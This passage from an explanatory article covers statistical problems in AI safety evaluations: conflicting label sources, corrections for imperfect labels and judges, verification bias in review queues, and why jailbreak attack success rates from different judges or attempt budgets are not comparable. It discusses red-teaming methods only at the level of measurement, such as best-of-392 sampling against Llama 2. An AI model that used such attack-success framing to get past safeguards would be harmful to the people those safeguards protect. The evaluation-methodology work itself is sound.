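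The label source affected which model came first. On an F1 score averaged over the two classes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 65.0 to 64.3 under the reviewers' labels, but GPT-5.4 led by 68.4 to 61.7 under the experts' labels. The 0.7-point gap under the reviewers' labels may be due to chance. Still, a reader who saw only one set of labels could not have known that the other set reversed the order.

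The choice of proposals also affected the results. The team tried a stricter instruction that told models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. Under the reviewers' labels, the standard instruction had a higher average F1 than the stricter one on all 1,099 proposals (54.9 to 51.1) but a lower one on the 327 (50.5 to 52.0). Weak proposals made up 42% of the full set and 64% of the smaller one. A larger share of weak proposals favours a strict judge, although the two sets may have differed in other ways.

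Each proposal in the study had only one expert, so the conflicts could reflect how strict that person was as well as what the experts and reviewers had been able to see. Two or three experts per proposal would have shown how often experts conflict with each other, so anyone copying the study for prompts should use more than one expert per prompt.

### Ways to report mixed labels

The simplest solution is to report a separate score for each label source. Readers can then see where a classifier is weak and weight the sources as they choose. However, some sources will supply few prompts. With 50 harmful prompts and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 points in either direction, so an evaluator may be unable to rank classifiers on that source's prompts.

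A company that has to choose one filter may still need a single figure. It can pool the scores using weights that match its expected traffic, as long as it publishes the weights. It should also report the weights at which the ranking would change. If filter X ranks first only when design-labelled prompts make up more than 80% of harmful traffic, a buyer can then judge whether that share is plausible.

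Another option is to keep only the prompts on which two sources agree. This works well if their errors are independent. In the opening example, adding a second, equally good set of labels and dropping the conflicts would remove about 10% of the prompts and raise the classifier's apparent recall from 62% to 88%, close to the true 90%.

Sources tend to conflict on the same difficult items, and removing those items makes a test easier, as happened in *ForeSight* when contested responses were removed. It can also remove more of one class than another. In SoundnessBench, keeping only proposals with agreed labels removed 42% of those that reviewers had rated sound but 8% of those they had rated weak. Scores on prompts with agreed labels are a useful check on the main result, but they shouldn't replace it.

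The fourth option is to have a panel relabel a random sample of the collection and use the results to correct the rest. This costs more, but it can reveal a consistent fault in one source, such as the benign labels that experts disputed in *How I Aligned Your Model*. The sample has to be random because the panel will find a higher rate of errors in prompts picked for looking doubtful than exists in the rest of the collection.

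### Correcting the totals

Medical researchers have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Applied to prompts, it is

true share = (labelled share − f) / (r − f)

where the labelled share is the proportion of prompts labelled harmful, r is the proportion of harmful prompts that the labels catch and f is the proportion of harmless prompts that they wrongly mark. In the opening example, the labels called 13.5% of prompts harmful. With r at 0.90 and f at 0.05, the true share is 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%, which is correct.

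The formula corrects the total but can't be used to identify which of the 135 harmful labels are wrong. It can also correct recall if the evaluator applies it separately to the prompts the classifier flagged and those it passed. Of the 135 flagged prompts, 61.7% have a harmful label, from which the formula estimates that 90 are harmful. Of the 865 others, 6.0% have a harmful label, and the formula estimates that 10 are harmful. This gives the correct recall of 90 out of 100.

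This second use requires an accurate value of f, and the labels and the classifier must make independent errors. If f is really 5%, an evaluator who believes it is 4% will get a corrected recall of 82%, and one who believes it is 5.5% will get 95%. Estimating f with a margin of error of one percentage point would require trustworthy second labels for about 1,800 harmless prompts. The error rates must also be measured on prompts similar to those being evaluated. Rates from blunt benchmark prompts won't suit disguised requests from a log.

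Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the need for known error rates. It combines a large set of cheap labels with a small random sample that also has trusted ones:

estimate = cheap-label share in the whole pool + (trusted share − cheap-label share) in the sample

Suppose 20% of 10,000 prompts are harmful according to their design labels, and a panel relabels a random 500. Of those 500, 105 are harmful according to the design labels and 90 according to the panel, a difference of 3 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 20% gives a corrected estimate of 17% for the whole pool.

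This method gives a more precise estimate than the panel's 500 labels alone. If the two sources conflict on 45 of the 500 prompts, the estimate of 17% has a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the panel's labels alone. The gain is larger when the cheap labels predict the panel's labels well. When they predict poorly, the basic method can be less precise than the panel's labels alone, and later versions give the cheap labels less weight to prevent this. To correct recall, the evaluator estimates the number of harmful prompts and how many of them the classifier flagged, then divides the second number by the first.

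The method assumes that the sample is random and that the trusted labels are accurate. It estimates how the panel would have labelled all 10,000 prompts. If the panel misreads fictional requests, the corrected figure will reflect the same mistake, and its small margin of error will make it look reliable.

### Prompts that nobody checked

A panel that reads only flagged prompts can't measure a filter's recall. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors are more likely to order a biopsy for a patient whose first test was positive.

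The problem could arise in a live review queue like the one at Google that Thomas and colleagues describe. A language model with a recall of 95.1% handled 41.5% of the queue and left the rest to human raters. If 500 violations entered such a queue, the model would wrongly dismiss about 25 of them. Anyone who calculated its recall from only the comments that reached the raters would get 100%, because those 25 would not be among them.

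Reviewing some of the unflagged prompts solves the problem only if the evaluator also weights them. Suppose 500 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 875 prompts. A team that reviews all the flagged prompts and a random tenth of the rest finds 400 harmful prompts in the first group and about 10 in the second.

| | True value | Raw counts | Weighted counts |
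|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 98% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 34% | 5% |
| Precision | 46% | 46% | 46% |

For the weighted figures, the team counts each unflagged prompt it reviewed as ten prompts, because it represents ten. The 10 misses become 100, and recall becomes 400 out of 500. Begg and Greenes used the same idea in a correction for medical tests that they published in 1983. Precision needs no correction because it depends only on flagged prompts, and the team reviewed all of those.

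The weighted recall is unbiased but imprecise. By chance, the sample could easily contain 7 or 13 harmful prompts instead of 10, which would put recall at 85% or 75%. The team could reduce this error by reviewing more of the unflagged prompts with middling classifier scores, as long as it samples at random within each score range and weights each range separately.

The correction fails if something besides the flag affects which prompts people review. For example, user complaints bring a filter's worst misses to reviewers. A team that counted each of those misses ten times would make the filter look worse than it is.

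### When attack success rates can be compared

The same problems affect attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that an imperfect judge changes the expected rate to

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where r and f are now the judge's rates of correct and false alarms on responses. Rogan and Gladen's correction is this equation solved for the true rate.

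In one example, two systems each fail in half of all attacks, and a judge labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and counts 16% of its safe responses as failures, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough to make two measured rates comparable.

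Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found a case of this in real data in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). They applied eight evaluators from published studies to the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two open Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of the researchers also labelled every response.

| Judged by | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
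| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A study using the HarmBench classifier could report that Llama-3 was the safer model, while one using OpenAI Moderation could report the opposite. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 responses that the annotator counted as successful attacks, and 14 of the 16 answered requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which reads the response without the prompt, counted 34 Llama-3 responses as successful attacks when the annotator did not. Nearly all were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

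Correcting the rates with Rogan and Gladen's standard formula would have made this comparison worse. Across the two models, OpenAI Moderation caught 27% of the attacks the annotator judged successful and wrongly counted 4.5% of the other responses as successes. With these figures, the formula gives an impossible success rate of about −5% for Llama-2 and a rate of 14% for Llama-3. It fails because it applies the same false alarm rate to both models, when the tool's actual rate was 2.2% for Llama-2 and 6.9% for Llama-3. Reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, would reveal this difference.

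Large differences are less sensitive to the choice of evaluator. Wan and colleagues also compared two ways of attacking the models, and the same one was more successful under all eight evaluators, by 58 to 91 points. The human labels are a reference point but can't be assumed correct, because they come from a single annotator, who wrote the criterion after a pilot. Whether or not the annotator was right, the order of two models a few points apart can change with the evaluator.

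The criterion for success also includes how many attempts an attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each prompt and needed only one to work, while the second generated a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When they sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 up to 50 times each at a high randomness setting, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once.

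Mislabelled prompts can invalidate the measure. The 160 prompts came from an earlier study, which labelled all of them as breaking AI companies' policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the 10 on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues consider one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Answering an acceptable question then counts as a successful attack. Pooling such prompts with carefully labelled ones raises every model's attack success rate, especially for helpful models.

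Readers often can't tell which criterion a study used. Of the 76 papers on attacking language models that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on a definition from earlier work or on whatever the evaluating model was built to detect. Even the cutoff can change the results. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% if only the top score did.

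### What to disclose

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for building safety evaluations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company asks developers to define what they want to measure before testing, validate AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results. Business Standard says the company distrusts AI graders because they may favour longer answers or models from their own developer, and may pass a harmful response because it includes a warning.

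Anthropic's undated guidance for grant applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, asks evaluators to calibrate graders against expert labels and report the agreement, read a sample of transcripts by hand, and release enough code, data and definitions for someone else to repeat the work. It lists using a model to grade itself or related models as a common fault, which addresses the risk of shared errors.

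The guidance also recommends avoiding ambiguous items. This is good advice when the ambiguity comes from careless writing, but a test that leaves out ambiguous dual-use requests won't show how a model handles them.

Validating a grader against experts doesn't check the labels on the prompts, which may come from several older collections. Checking those labels requires a separate record for each one. The example below shows what such records could look like for the request about household cleaning products that give off a dangerous gas. The dates are invented.

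| Field | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Label source | One moderator, on arrival | Panel of five raters |
| Date | June 2024 | June 2026 |
| Policy version | Company usage policy, version 3 | Panel instructions, version 1 |
| Information shown | Three earlier messages | The request alone |
| Individual votes | Harmless | 3 harmful, 2 harmless |

If the source of each label is recorded, an evaluator can score each kind of label separately or change how much weight each kind gets. The date shows which later events the labeller could have known about. The policy version helps to distinguish a changed rule from a changed judgement. A record of what the panel was shown would reveal, in this case, that it never saw the messages about a bathroom that smelled of chlorine. With the individual votes, an evaluator can count the prompt as contested instead of harmful.

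A team that adds a panel label to an old prompt should keep the original label and store the new one beside it. The team should also record how the prompt was chosen for review and its probability of being chosen, because nobody can correct for verification bias later without that probability.
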